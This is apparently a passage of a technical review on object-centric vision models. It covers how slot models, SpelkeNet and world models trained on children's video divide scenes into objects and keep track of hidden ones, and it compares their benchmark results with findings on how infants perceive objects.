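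Relations hold between entries in the list. A scene with seven objects has 42 ordered pairs, each of which could stand in relations such as "behind", "inside" or "supported by". A later part of the model can calculate some of these from the objects' positions, but this magnifies errors in the list. In the weakly supervised work, a program that learns logical rules found "contains a yellow sphere" with labels for 1% of the images. It failed to find "blue sphere in front of yellow cube" with labels for 25%, but succeeded with 75%, when colours and positions had become accurate enough.

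*Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* reviews evidence that infants sort the events they see into categories such as occlusion, containment and collision. Whether a spoon goes behind a mug or into it, the list of objects contains the same two items before and after. An auditor looking for the concept of containment would have to examine how the model predicts the spoon will move when someone lifts the mug.

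Goals are harder still, because they may make no visible difference at the time. A photograph of a hand on a mug could show someone about to drink or someone about to clear the table. The objects, their properties and their positions are the same in both cases, so a model would need to use what happened earlier or what it predicts will happen next to tell them apart.

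## Whether the objects a model finds are the ones people see

The first disagreement is about whether a model divides scenes as people do. A slot model's division depends on how many slots compete, and a segmentation model's depends on the outlines people drew to train it. A group at Stanford University now trains video models to identify objects by what moves together, which is the cue infants start from.

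### Too few slots and too many

The adjusted Rand index gives a low score both to a model that splits objects and to one that merges them, so *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) introduced a separate measure for each error. Precision is the share of pixel pairs grouped together by the model that belong to the same object, and it falls when the model merges objects. Recall is the share of pixel pairs belonging to the same object that the model groups together, and it falls when the model splits objects.

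Suppose an image shows a mug and a book, each occupying four pixels. Each object contains 6 pairs of pixels, so 12 pairs belong together. A model that puts all eight pixels in one slot groups 28 pairs, of which 12 are right, so its precision is 0.43 and its recall is 1. A model that splits each object in half and gives each half its own slot groups only 4 pairs, all of them right, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.33. The published versions of precision and recall also correct for chance agreement, and the ordinary index always lies between the two.

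The researchers trained Slot Attention on CLEVR scenes, which need at most 11 slots (ten objects and a background), and varied the number of slots both during and after training. A model trained with about 11 slots hardly changed when it later received more, but it merged objects when it received fewer. Training with too many slots made the model split objects, sometimes along lines a person would recognise, such as the sides of a cube. Training with too few made it both split and merge objects. Changing the number of slots after training did not fix the errors in either case. Two other slot models behaved much the same way on four further data sets.

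The table shows what this could mean for one photograph of a mug, a book, a phone, a lamp and a pen on a desk in front of a wall. The lists are invented, but their errors are the kinds the study found.

| Slots in training | The auditor's list | If the auditor deletes the mug |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mug with half of the book; other half of the book with the phone; lamp with the wall; desk with the pen | Half of the book goes too. |
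| 7 | Mug; book; phone; lamp; pen; desk; wall | Only the mug goes. |
| 12 | Mug body; mug handle; book cover; book spine; phone; lampshade; lamp stand; pen; lit part of the desk; shaded part of the desk; left of the wall; right of the wall | The handle stays unless the auditor deletes it as well. |

Seven slots work here only because the photograph contains five things plus a desk and a wall. The same model would use seven slots for a photograph of one dog on a lawn. The list with twelve entries is not exactly wrong, since people know what a handle is, but they would not normally count a handle as a separate thing on the desk.

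A designer can't find the right number of slots by checking how well the model reconstructs its images, because more slots usually improve reconstruction even when they split objects into pieces. Across the CLEVR models, reconstruction quality had a correlation of 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with the ordinary index.

Recall fell much less as slots increased when the researchers trained models to draw a scene from a new viewpoint instead of redrawing the view they had received. The drop became noticeable only with 48 slots for scenes that needed five. The researchers suggest that a model gains nothing from splitting an object in this task, because an object's parts always change viewpoint together. Infants use a similar cue, which also depends on what changes together.

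### Letting the number vary

More recent methods start with too many slots and try to keep only the useful ones. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earlier model that splits a train into unrelated parts. Its method stores a shared set of 512 typical slot vectors, called prototypes. After a first round of Slot Attention, it matches each slot to the nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps one of those slots and runs Slot Attention again with the reduced set.

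This could remove the duplicate slots on the train, but it could also remove an object. Two identical mugs on a desk would probably match the same prototype, so the method would treat the second mug's slot as a duplicate. An auditor would then see one entry for two mugs.

The QASA model of Ouyang and colleagues chooses slots by the quality of their attention. In training, it takes slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches, and skips any slot whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. On COCO photographs, the instance mBO was 25.5 without selection and 25.3 with the coverage rule alone. Adding the quality rule raised it to 35.0, and also skipping redundant slots raised it to 36.7. The model also depends much less on the initial number of slots. On scenes with 11 to 23 objects, it scored 39.1 with 30 slots and 38.7 with 64.

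Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots instead of discarding them. If *p*ₙ and *q*ₙ are the attention that two slots give to patch *n*, their overlap is

overlap = Σₙ *p*ₙ*q*ₙ / Σₙ (*p*ₙ + *q*ₙ − *p*ₙ*q*ₙ)

Suppose a mug covers two patches, one showing its body and the other its handle. If two slots each give 0.5 to both patches, their overlap is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. If one slot gives 0.9 to the body and 0.1 to the handle, and the other does the reverse, the overlap is 0.18 / 1.82, or 0.10. A threshold of 0.2 would merge the first pair but not the second. Merging therefore helps when slots share the same patches of an object, but it is less likely to reunite an object whose parts are in separate slots.

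The model merged slots about 8 times per image on the crowded rendered scenes, where it started with 25 slots, and less than once per image on COCO, where it started with 8. Merging also made some edits work better. In examples from a slot model that generates images, deleting one of several slots that shared an object left traces of the object, while deleting the merged slot removed all of it.

On COCO, however, adding merging to DINOSAUR raised the class score from 38.8 to 42.8 but the instance score only from 32.3 to 32.9. With SPOT, the instance score fell slightly, from 35.0 to 34.8. This is probably because many merges joined neighbouring objects of the same class, such as two people, rather than fragments of one object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues acknowledge that DINO features do not reliably separate such neighbours.

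These methods reduce the damage from a badly chosen number of slots, but how finely they divide a scene still depends on other settings, such as the size of the prototype store, the share of patches to cover, or the overlap at which slots merge. Chatzisavvas and colleagues estimate their threshold from the data, but for some data sets they use a lower threshold than the same rule would give for others. An auditor would need to know these settings as well as the list.

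### Whether two training runs agree

Researchers often train a slot model several times and report how much its score varies. DINOSAUR's instance mBO on VOC has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. For slot merging, Chatzisavvas and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.17 points on VOC and 1.32 on the rendered scenes of MOVi-C, each over three runs.

Runs with similar scores can still produce different lists of objects. One run might separate the mug from its handle and keep the lamp whole, while another splits the lamp and keeps the mug whole, and both could get the same score. The 2023 study of slot numbers also used three runs for every setting, but it compared each run only with the reference masks, not with the other runs.

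Researchers could easily make the missing comparison by applying the adjusted Rand index to the masks from two training runs on the same photographs, which would not require human outlines. It would also make sense to run one trained model twice on each photograph, because Slot Attention draws its starting slots at random. Without such figures, the best evidence about stability is indirect and not encouraging. It comes from related methods, and includes the large differences between runs of Neural Concept Binder.

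### Dividing a scene by imagined pushes

A model that grouped things by whether they move together, as infants do, would not need a fixed number of slots. But it would also have to work on still photographs, which have no movement to group by.

In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pairs of video frames a fraction of a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame but only about 1% of the patches of the second, and has to fill in the rest. Most of the second frame consists of pieces of the first that have shifted slightly, so the network can copy the appearance of things from the first frame and needs the visible patches mainly to work out how those things have moved. In one video of a horse and rider, a single patch was enough to determine the movement of the camera, and another determined the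 position of the horse and rider together.

A trained counterfactual world model predicts how a scene would look after a change that never took place. To pick out a mug, for example, a person copies one patch of it to a position slightly to the right in an otherwise hidden second frame, and the model fills in the rest. If the model has learned that mugs move as wholes, it draws the entire mug further to the right. The pixels that shift make up the object.

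The method has a weakness, because the network gives only one answer. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body might stay still or move with it. A network that must give a single prediction tends to average the two, and the result is a blur. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built SpelkeNet to avoid this. It predicts a probability for each possible movement of each patch, and it learned from about 7,000 hours of video. It finds the object at a chosen point as follows:

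1. **Predict motion.** For every patch, the model estimates the probability that it will move while the camera stays still. Mugs usually get a high value and walls a low one.
2. **Poke.** The user, or an automatic procedure, picks a point that is likely to move and gives it a small displacement, such as a few pixels to the right.
3. **See what moves along.** The model predicts a displacement for every other patch, given the poke.
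4. **Repeat.** The procedure pokes the same point in other directions and samples several predictions for each. The main tests used eight directions and three samples.
5. **Group.** The procedure measures how consistently each patch followed the pokes, and keeps those above a threshold.

If *f*ᵣ is the displacement in poke *r*, *E*ᵣ(*u*) is the predicted displacement of patch *u*, and *R* is the number of pokes, the measure in the last step is

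*d*(*u*) = (1/*R*) Σᵣ *f*ᵣ · *E*ᵣ(*u*)

For example, suppose the procedure pokes a mug one unit to the right and then one unit to the left. The model predicts that the handle will move 0.9 units in the direction of each poke, and that a nearby cat will move 0.4 units to the right both times. Multiplying each movement by its poke, with right as positive, gives 0.9 and 0.9 for the handle, which average 0.9, and 0.4 and −0.4 for the cat, which average zero. Averaging over pokes in opposite directions therefore removes things that move independently of the poke.

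To list every object in a photograph, the procedure pokes many points and records how each pixel responds to each poke. A clustering step then groups pixels with similar responses into masks. Nobody sets the number of objects in advance, but the result depends on the thresholds and on which points the procedure happens to poke.

### How well the pushes match human judgement

Venkatesh and colleagues also built SpelkeBench, a set of about 500 images with outlines of Spelke objects. Most come from EntitySeg, a collection of photographs in which people had already outlined nearly everything. The researchers excluded "stuff" such as sky and ground, and things that do not normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. From the rest, they chose varied photographs that contained only suitable outlines. They outlined objects themselves in about 50 images of robots at work. Nobody tested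 the outlines by moving the objects, so they record what people believe would move together.

In the main test, the model receives one point on each object and must outline the object. Average recall is the share of objects whose predicted mask overlaps the reference by more than a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The other score is the average overlap. SAM2 is a newer version of the Segment Anything Model.

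| Model | Source of the grouping | Average recall | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | Predicted movement | 0.541 | 0.681 |
| SAM2 | Human outlines | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| Counterfactual world model | Predicted movement | 0.327 | 0.481 |
| DINO | Appearance | 0.271 | 0.499 |
| DINOv2 (the better of two sizes) | Appearance | 0.252 | 0.493 |

SpelkeNet did better than SAM2 without learning from any outlines. SAM2 often outlined a printed design, or a person's skin but not their clothes. DINO tended to merge objects of the same kind, and the older world model merged neighbouring objects because its predictions were blurred.

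An auditor who wants a full list has no points to start from, and the advantage is smaller without them. Precision here is the share of the model's masks that match an object, and F1 combines precision with recall. CutLER and ProMerge group the features of networks such as DINO without using labels.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
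| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CutLER | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| SAM2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

SAM2 finds the most objects but also produces many masks of parts and patterns. Its list would contain the mug, its logo and perhaps its rim. SpelkeNet's list is closer to a human one, but it still misses about half the objects by this strict measure, and its F1 score is barely above ProMerge's.

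Another experiment depends less on human opinion. Each of its 100 tests has two photographs of a scene, taken before and after an object moved. A user clicks on the object in the first photograph, a model outlines it, and an editing program shifts the outlined region. If the outline leaves out an object's handle, the handle stays behind in the edited picture. SpelkeNet's outlines produced edits closer to the real result than SAM's did in all four editing programs Venkatesh and colleagues tried. With the best program, the overlap between the moved object and its true position was 0.78 using SpelkeNet's outlines and 0.63 using SAM's.

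### A model trained on children's video

SpelkeNet's video included far more places and activities than a baby sees. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to find objects from children's own experience. The researchers trained a counterfactual world model on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 children, aged from about five months to five years. At ten waking hours a day, that is roughly three months of experience. The model receives the first frame and 10% of the patches of the second, and finds objects through the same kind of imagined push as SpelkeNet. "Zero-shot" means the researchers gave it no labelled examples of any task.

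The model scored 0.50 for average overlap on SpelkeBench, and 0.61 when trained instead on the larger and more varied video collection. SAM2 scored 0.62, and the best version of Mask2Former, which learned from human outlines, scored 0.51. Segmentation was the slowest of the model's abilities to develop and was still improving at the end of training, so 0.50 may not be the highest score possible with the original kind of training video.

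Aw and colleagues also provide the fairest comparison of movement with appearance, because they extracted objects from the same networks in two ways. One method uses imagined pushes, and the other starts from a patch on the object and collects the patches with the most similar vectors. The table gives the average overlap on SpelkeBench for 256 × 256 pixel images.

| Network | Training video or images | Similar vectors | Imagined pushes |
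|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 170 million parameters | Children's cameras | 0.417 | 0.496 |
| World model, 1 billion parameters | Children's cameras | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| World model, 170 million parameters | Large collection | 0.383 | 0.522 |
| World model, 1 billion parameters | Large collection | 0.385 | 0.610 |
| DINOv3 | Children's cameras | 0.484 | – |
| DINOv3 | Its usual images | 0.484 | – |

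Pushes worked better than similarity in every world model, and only pushes benefited from the larger collection. But DINOv3, which learns from the appearance of single images, came within two points of the world model when both were trained on the children's video. With 512 by 512 pixel images, DINOv3 scored 0.519 after training on that video and 0.568 after its usual training, which is better than the world model trained on the children's video.

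Both comparisons are slightly uneven. The larger images gave DINOv3 four times as many pixels as the world model, while the smaller ones gave it a coarser grid of patches. Aw and colleagues also reported DINOv3's results using the layer and threshold that worked best on the test images, which inflates its scores. Even so, the gap between movement and appearance is much narrower than the original SpelkeBench results suggested. Those results used DINO's attention maps, which seem to be a poor way to extract objects from such a network.

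Aw and colleagues tested cohesion more directly with 100 pairs of photographs in which a hand moves something on a table. The model receives the first photograph, the hand's new position and some unchanged background, and has to predict the second photograph. The 20 cohesion pairs test whether the model predicts that the whole object moves when the hand moves part of it.

The billion-parameter model trained on the children's video predicted the object's movement to within 50% of the correct value in 98% of the cohesion trials. It did so in 99% of trials where one object moved and a separate one had to stay still, and in 83% to 84% of trials where one object rested on another. V-JEPA2, a video model that predicts features instead of pixels, did well after its usual training, but after training on the children's video, its prediction was closer to the correct outcome than to the unchanged scene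 in only 37% of trials across all types.

A version of the world model trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded when the child was 9 to 30 months old, did about as well on most tasks, as did versions that received the video only once and roughly in the order of recording. This is good evidence that a learner with suitable built-in preferences can acquire cohesion from one child's surroundings. But the preferences are substantial. The researchers designed the prediction task to separate movement from appearance and supplied the instructions for pushing, comparing and grouping. When they hid 45% of both frames instead of most of the second, the score for imagined pushes fell from 0.496 to 0.213.

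The comparison with infants is also inexact, because the infants who saw the parts of the moving rod as one object were four months old, younger than any child who wore a camera. An older child already knows about objects and chooses what to look at and handle, so the recordings may show cohesion more clearly than a young infant's view would.

### Where the models and infants part

The models group surface patterns with the objects they are on, just as infants group differently coloured parts that move together. A logo moves with its bottle, so a push on the logo should move the whole bottle. SAM2 can separate the logo from the bottle, because people sometimes outline logos.

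Models and people also seem to agree about stacked objects. When Venkatesh and colleagues pushed the lowest object in a stack, SpelkeNet's mask included everything the object supported, much as infants treat touching objects as one. An auditor's list of objects therefore depends on where the push lands. Pushing a saucer gives the saucer and the mug on it, while pushing the mug should give only the mug, so two entries can overlap without either being a mistake.

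Venkatesh and colleagues count SAM's separate masks for shadows as errors, because a shadow does not move independently. But a model that learned only from pixels has no obvious reason to separate a mug from its shadow, since the two move together. Their paper does not report a separate score for shadows.

People would list some objects that do not move, such as fixed furniture. SpelkeBench leaves out kitchen sinks because they do not move, and a model that follows the benchmark would leave them out too. An adult listing what is in a kitchen would include the sink. Young infants might not separate it from the counter, since they see no gap and no movement between the two. A model can therefore treat the sink as an infant might and still give an auditor an incomplete list.

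When SpelkeNet predicts the effect of pushing cloth or a plastic cover, the movement stays near the point of the push. The same might happen with a heap, although SpelkeBench does not specifically test heaps or things that break apart. A push on spilled sugar might produce a small patch of sugar with no natural edge. That would fit the finding that infants do not follow a pile of sand as they follow a solid object, but the auditor would get a different entry for every push.

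The physics test has no equivalent of the broken-cracker experiment with infants. Its objects all stay in one piece, and the model's input covers only two moments less than half a second apart. A model could pass every cohesion trial by treating connected things as always moving together, without representing that a cup stops being one object when it breaks.

Infants also have to distinguish an object's movement from their own, as they did with the rod in the swinging chair experiment. Researchers solved this problem for the models by giving SpelkeNet a signal that the camera is still and giving the child-trained model unchanged corners of the image for the same purpose. Aw and colleagues reply that animals have comparable signals from the inner ear and from their own movement commands.

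### A test that would separate movement from appearance

Neither Venkatesh and colleagues nor Aw and colleagues tested a slot model on SpelkeBench. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that slot models do not scale to complex scenes because they perform poorly with too many or too few slots. The 2023 study supports this for older models, but QASA now works with a wide range of slot numbers and finds objects in everyday photographs. ProMerge and CutLER are the closest published substitutes because they also group pretrained features, and their F1 scores are only slightly below SpelkeNet's. Researchers could run DINOSAUR, SPOT and QASA on the benchmark without retraining them.

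A single overall score would probably not show whether a model finds the objects people see. In most photographs, the parts that would move together also look alike and have clear edges, so a model can score well with either cue. Kellman and Spelke learned more from displays in which the two cues conflicted. A comparable test for models would use photographs of objects with sharply different parts, such as a hammer with a painted handle, and of separate objects that touch and look the same, such as two stacked white bowls. Someone would then push each object and film what moved, so that the correct answers did not depend on opinion.

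If slot models joined the parts of the hammer and separated the bowls as often as SpelkeNet did, appearance would be enough to divide a scene the way people do, and the choice between slots and movement would matter little to an auditor. If they split the hammer and merged the bowls while SpelkeNet did not, training on movement would have a clear advantage. The test should also include several training runs of each model, and some sinks, shadows and heaps outlined by ordinary people, because an auditor needs the things people would list as well as the things that move.

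## Whether models keep track of objects they cannot see

If someone lays a newspaper over the mug, people still count the mug among the things on the desk. A model has less evidence of it, because the image patches where the mug was now show newsprint. The imagined pushes that pick out a visible mug don't work on a hidden one, because a push has to start from a visible point. Most researchers who study hidden objects have instead adapted a method used to test infants, which compares possible and impossible events.

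### Prediction error in place of looking time

A video model has no gaze to measure, but many video models predict how a video will continue. Researchers treat the size of the prediction error as the model's "surprise". The model receives the frames up to some moment and predicts a representation *ẑ*ₜ of a later frame. It then encodes the real frame as *z*ₜ, and the surprise is the distance between the two:

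surpriseₜ = ‖*ẑ*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen drops to show either the ball or an empty floor. If the model still predicts the ball, its prediction error should be larger when the floor is empty.

A single prediction error means little, because busy videos are hard to predict even when nothing impossible happens. Researchers therefore compare matched videos and count a pair as correct if the model's surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four videos. In one set, a ball rolling down a path either continues straight or swerves, with or without a brick in its way. Swerving is possible only if there is a brick to bounce off, and continuing straight is possible only if there isn't. Each movement appears once as possible and once as impossible, so a model can't succeed just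 because it finds one movement harder to predict.

The familiarity objection to infant experiments mostly doesn't apply to a frozen model, because the model doesn't change during the test. But prediction error can still reflect something other than impossibility. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured the prediction error of Meta's V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks. The error rose and fell with the amount of movement and did not distinguish the moments that human viewers had rated as surprising.

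A model can also detect some violations without remembering a hidden object. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's surprise rises when an object jumps to a random location. If the jump happens in plain sight, comparing neighbouring frames is enough to detect it, so the result would not show whether the model keeps track of a mug hidden under a newspaper.

### Two models with built-in objects

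*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADEPT, a system that keeps an explicit list of objects. One part outlines the objects in each frame and estimates their size, position and speed, treating large screens as thin boxes and everything else as ellipsoids. A physics program then moves the objects forward in many slightly different simulations, and the system gives more weight to those that match the next frame. An object that goes behind a screen stays in the simulations because the system doesn't give a simulation less weight when a hidden object is missing from the frame.

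ADEPT measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability of what appears. If simulations with 98% of the weight have a cube behind the screen, and the screen drops to reveal nothing, the surprise is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. If the cube is there, the surprise is 0.02. ADEPT did better than chance in all eight of its test scenarios, including the rotating screen, and roughly matched adult judgements. The models without explicit objects did not. An auditor could read the assumed position of a hidden object directly from ADEPT's list, although a mug and a book would both be recorded as ellipsoids. But the designers wrote the physics, so ADEPT's success doesn't show that a model can learn object permanence.

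PLATO (2022) learned physics from video. It represents each object with a short code, remembers earlier codes, and predicts the next ones from the objects' interactions. Its designers compared it with a "flat" model that represented the whole scene with a single code of the same total length. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the impossible videos produced the higher surprise, averaged over five training runs.

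| What the impossible videos violate | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity (objects follow connected paths) | 89 | 71 |
| Persistence (objects don't vanish) | 68 | 51 |
| Solidity (objects don't pass through each other) | 72 | 50 |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep their shape and other features) | 66 | 49 |
| Inertia (objects don't change direction without a cause) | 73 | 69 |

The flat model performed at chance on tests of persistence, solidity and unchangeableness, even though its next-frame predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. PLATO needed only about 28 hours of video to show clear effects. This is strong evidence that object structure helps a model learn to predict hidden objects.

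However, PLATO's input included the correct mask of every object in every frame and identified which masks belonged to the same object over time. When a ball came out from behind a screen, PLATO didn't have to match it to the ball that had gone in. A slot model without labels has to do this matching itself.

### What happens to a slot when its object disappears

Slot models for video begin each frame with the slots from the previous frame, so that a slot can follow its object. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails when the object is hidden. Slot Attention rescales each slot's attention to sum to one across the patches. Suppose a newspaper covers the mug, and the mug's slot gets shares of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 of three newspaper patches. Rescaling raises these to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so the newspaper updates the slot as strongly as the mug would if it were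 visible. An auditor who had labeled the slot "mug" would then find that it represents a newspaper.

One remedy is to update a hidden object's slot from the model's own predictions. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) does this in a model called Loci-Looped, which keeps a clear representation of the object even when it fails to return at the expected time. Without this feedback, returning objects switch slots. But Loci-Looped needs an image of the empty background as extra information.

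*Dual-State Slot Attention* instead gives each slot a separate memory for the identity of its object. It tests this on 53 rendered clips in which an object disappears completely and comes back. The model's adjusted Rand index over whole clips was 71.3, compared with 47.4 for an earlier model, SlotContrast. This score also covers all the visible objects, so it is a weak test of memory. Another model, RandSF.Q, scored 69.1 on the same clips. But when Paudel and colleagues tested it on other videos, objects hidden for more than a second seldom returned to their original slots. RandSF.Q did slightly worse than SlotContrast with a still camera and somewhat better with a moving one.

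The iSEE model compares the attention a slot receives with the most that the same slot has received before. If *e*ₜ measures the slot's attention at time *t*, the ratio is

*ê*ₜ = *e*ₜ / max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁)

The model freezes the slot's description of the object's appearance when a version of this ratio, computed near the object's last position, falls below a threshold. It unfreezes the description when the slot's attention recovers anywhere in the image. Meanwhile, a separate component keeps updating the object's position by following whatever now covers the place where the object was last visible. This component learns only from where objects reappear.

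Paudel and colleagues tested the model on rendered scenes in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it away. In the table, "same slot" is the percentage of cases in which the target returned to its original slot. "Located" is a position score out of 100 for a target carried inside a cone. A predicted box counts as correct even if it overlaps the true box only loosely. RAM is a tracking program trained with labels for the visible objects.

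| Model | Extra information | Same slot, hidden up to 1 s | Same slot, hidden over 4.2 s | Located while carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | None | 63.4 | 23.9 | 3.5 |
| Loci-Looped | Background image | 53.1 | 25.4 | 32.9 |
| iSEE | None | 95.1 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| RAM | Boxes, identities, visibility | 90.2 | 88.7 | 81.0 |

Slots alone do not provide object permanence, since SlotContrast usually lost track of an object hidden for more than a second. Most of the improvement in keeping an object in the same slot came from the freezing rule, which has no learned parts. Adding this rule to SlotContrast raised the overall rate at which objects returned to the same slot from 32% to 78%, and the complete iSEE model reached 86%. Predicting a hidden object's position depended much more on the component that tracks position.

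Real video is harder for these models. In video filmed from a moving car, other cars returned to their original slots after 48% of occlusions with iSEE and 29% with SlotContrast. A slot can also switch to a similar-looking object while its own is hidden. The freezing rule cannot distinguish a covered mug from one that someone has taken away, because the slot's attention falls in both cases. The model could therefore keep a missing mug on the list until something similar appears.

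### Video models without objects

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, has no slots and no list of objects. Its encoder turns video into vectors, and its predictor fills in the vectors for parts of the video that researchers hide. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it on three sets of paired possible and impossible videos in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. It identified the possible video in 98% of pairs from the original IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. Untrained networks stayed near 50%, and a model that predicts pixels did little better.

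A smaller version of V-JEPA scored between 71% and 86% on the three sets for object permanence alone, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a model can acquire intuitive physics by learning to predict, without built-in knowledge of objects. That would weaken the case for slots. But they chose the length of past video that gave the best result for each property and model, which raises all the scores. V-JEPA also did not clearly beat untrained networks on solidity, even though infants as young as two and a half months look longer at violations of it.

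IntPhys 2 has moving cameras and more realistic scenes, and it hides objects for longer. The table gives the percentages reported in 2025. The models' scores on the main set are the best of several runs. The answers to the held-out set are unpublished. Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia, predicts video one chunk at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave written answers to questions about the videos.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
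|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

V-JEPA's performance fell from nearly perfect on the first test to nearly chance. It may have learned something about hidden objects that works only in simple scenes, or its earlier success may have depended on something else.

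The models may have been trained on the wrong videos. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (December 2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials and 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video.

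The result is weak evidence about infant experience, because none of the models did well enough to reveal a difference between training sets. Su and colleagues also found that the surprise curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, so small amounts of noise could decide which average was higher. The cameras recorded only a fraction of what the children saw and nothing about their intentions to move. Aw and colleagues' world model learned from similar film that objects move as wholes, but its tests did not require it to remember hidden objects.

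### Reading the prediction for a hidden region

A surprise score reflects everything in the video, not only the hidden object. Xie and Alanwar built a test that examines only the model's prediction for where the object should be.

Researchers rendered pairs of worlds in which a ball moves along a row at a constant speed. In one world the ball keeps going, and in the other it vanishes at a set moment. The worlds are identical until that moment, and afterwards they differ only in the band of the image that contains the ball's path. From then on, the researchers withheld this band from V-JEPA 2, whose predictor had to fill it in. The model therefore received the same input for both worlds, and its only information about the ball came from the frames before the band was withheld.

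The researchers also encoded both complete worlds, to find out what the hidden region's vectors would be with the ball and without it. They then checked which of the two the prediction was closer to. *P*(present) is the share of 60 scenes in which it was closer to the world with the ball. They also measured by how much:

*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*ₐ‖ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*ₚ‖) / ‖*z*ₚ − *z*ₐ‖

Here *ẑ* is the prediction, and *z*ₚ and *z*ₐ are the vectors for the worlds with the ball present and absent. A positive *e* means the prediction is closer to *z*ₚ, the world with the ball.

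One set of controls used scenes in which no ball ever appeared to check whether the method was biased towards finding one. Another tested how well a model would do if it only copied its last view of the ball. The table gives *P*(present) for the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2, by the number of seconds since the object was last visible.

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
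| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Same test, no ball ever shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, copy of the last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Same test, no ball ever shown | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Stationary ball, copy of the last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For a moving ball, *P*(present) fell from 0.92 to 0.00 within 0.27 seconds, or two frames. The smaller and larger versions also lost the ball almost immediately. The predictor kept a stationary ball in some scenes, but after about half a second it did worse than a copy of the last view.

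In a further test, a box closed over the ball, sometimes moved, and then opened. *P*(present) was only 0.05 for a moving box that had been closed for half a second, and it soon fell to zero. In a control, a ball left the frame as the box closed. A model that merely predicted a ball somewhere in the scene would respond the same way in both cases, so comparing them can show whether a prediction is specific to the box. Cosmos predicted a ball in a stationary box after two seconds, but with a moving box it was no more likely to predict one than when the ball had left the frame.

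V-JEPA 2 retained some of the information. For 3.5 seconds, a probe could detect from the encoder's vectors for a closed box whether there was a ball inside, with 0.91 to 1.00 accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so these vectors can include information from frames before the box closed. But when the researchers applied a probe trained on the encoder's vectors to the predictor's output for an opening box, it detected a ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays.

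The predictor's output also contained a faint trace of the ball. As *P*(present) fell from 0.92 to 0.00, *e* fell only from +0.014 to −0.030, still above the −0.094 measured when no ball had ever appeared. "Lost" therefore means only that the prediction looked more like an empty scene than like one with a ball.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor fills in a hidden region from the surrounding patches, not from earlier frames. When they showed the ball again at the end of a clip, the prediction changed only for the moment just before the ball returned. When they hid 90% of the rest of the image, the middle-sized version kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two versions did not. This is consistent with their suggestion but does not prove it.

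All these scenes came from one simple renderer, so the model might do better with real objects, but the few tests with real hands were not encouraging. After a hand closed over a coin, even the encoder's vectors for the hand barely indicated whether the coin was there.

### How a score can rise without the expectation

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes with balls and boxes. *P*(present) for a ball in a closed box rose to 1.00 at every delay, while both controls stayed at or near zero. On backgrounds taken from real video, it was between 0.85 and 0.97. So a network of this kind can learn to represent a hidden object without slots, and it needs little training to do so.

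The trained predictor may still have learned something cruder than object permanence. When a ball vanished from view and the end of the clip showed that its path was empty, the predictor often still filled in a ball for the period before that. A predictor trained on natural video with a different pattern of hidden regions revised its answer given the same evidence. An audit should therefore check whether an object leaves the list once it is gone from the scene.

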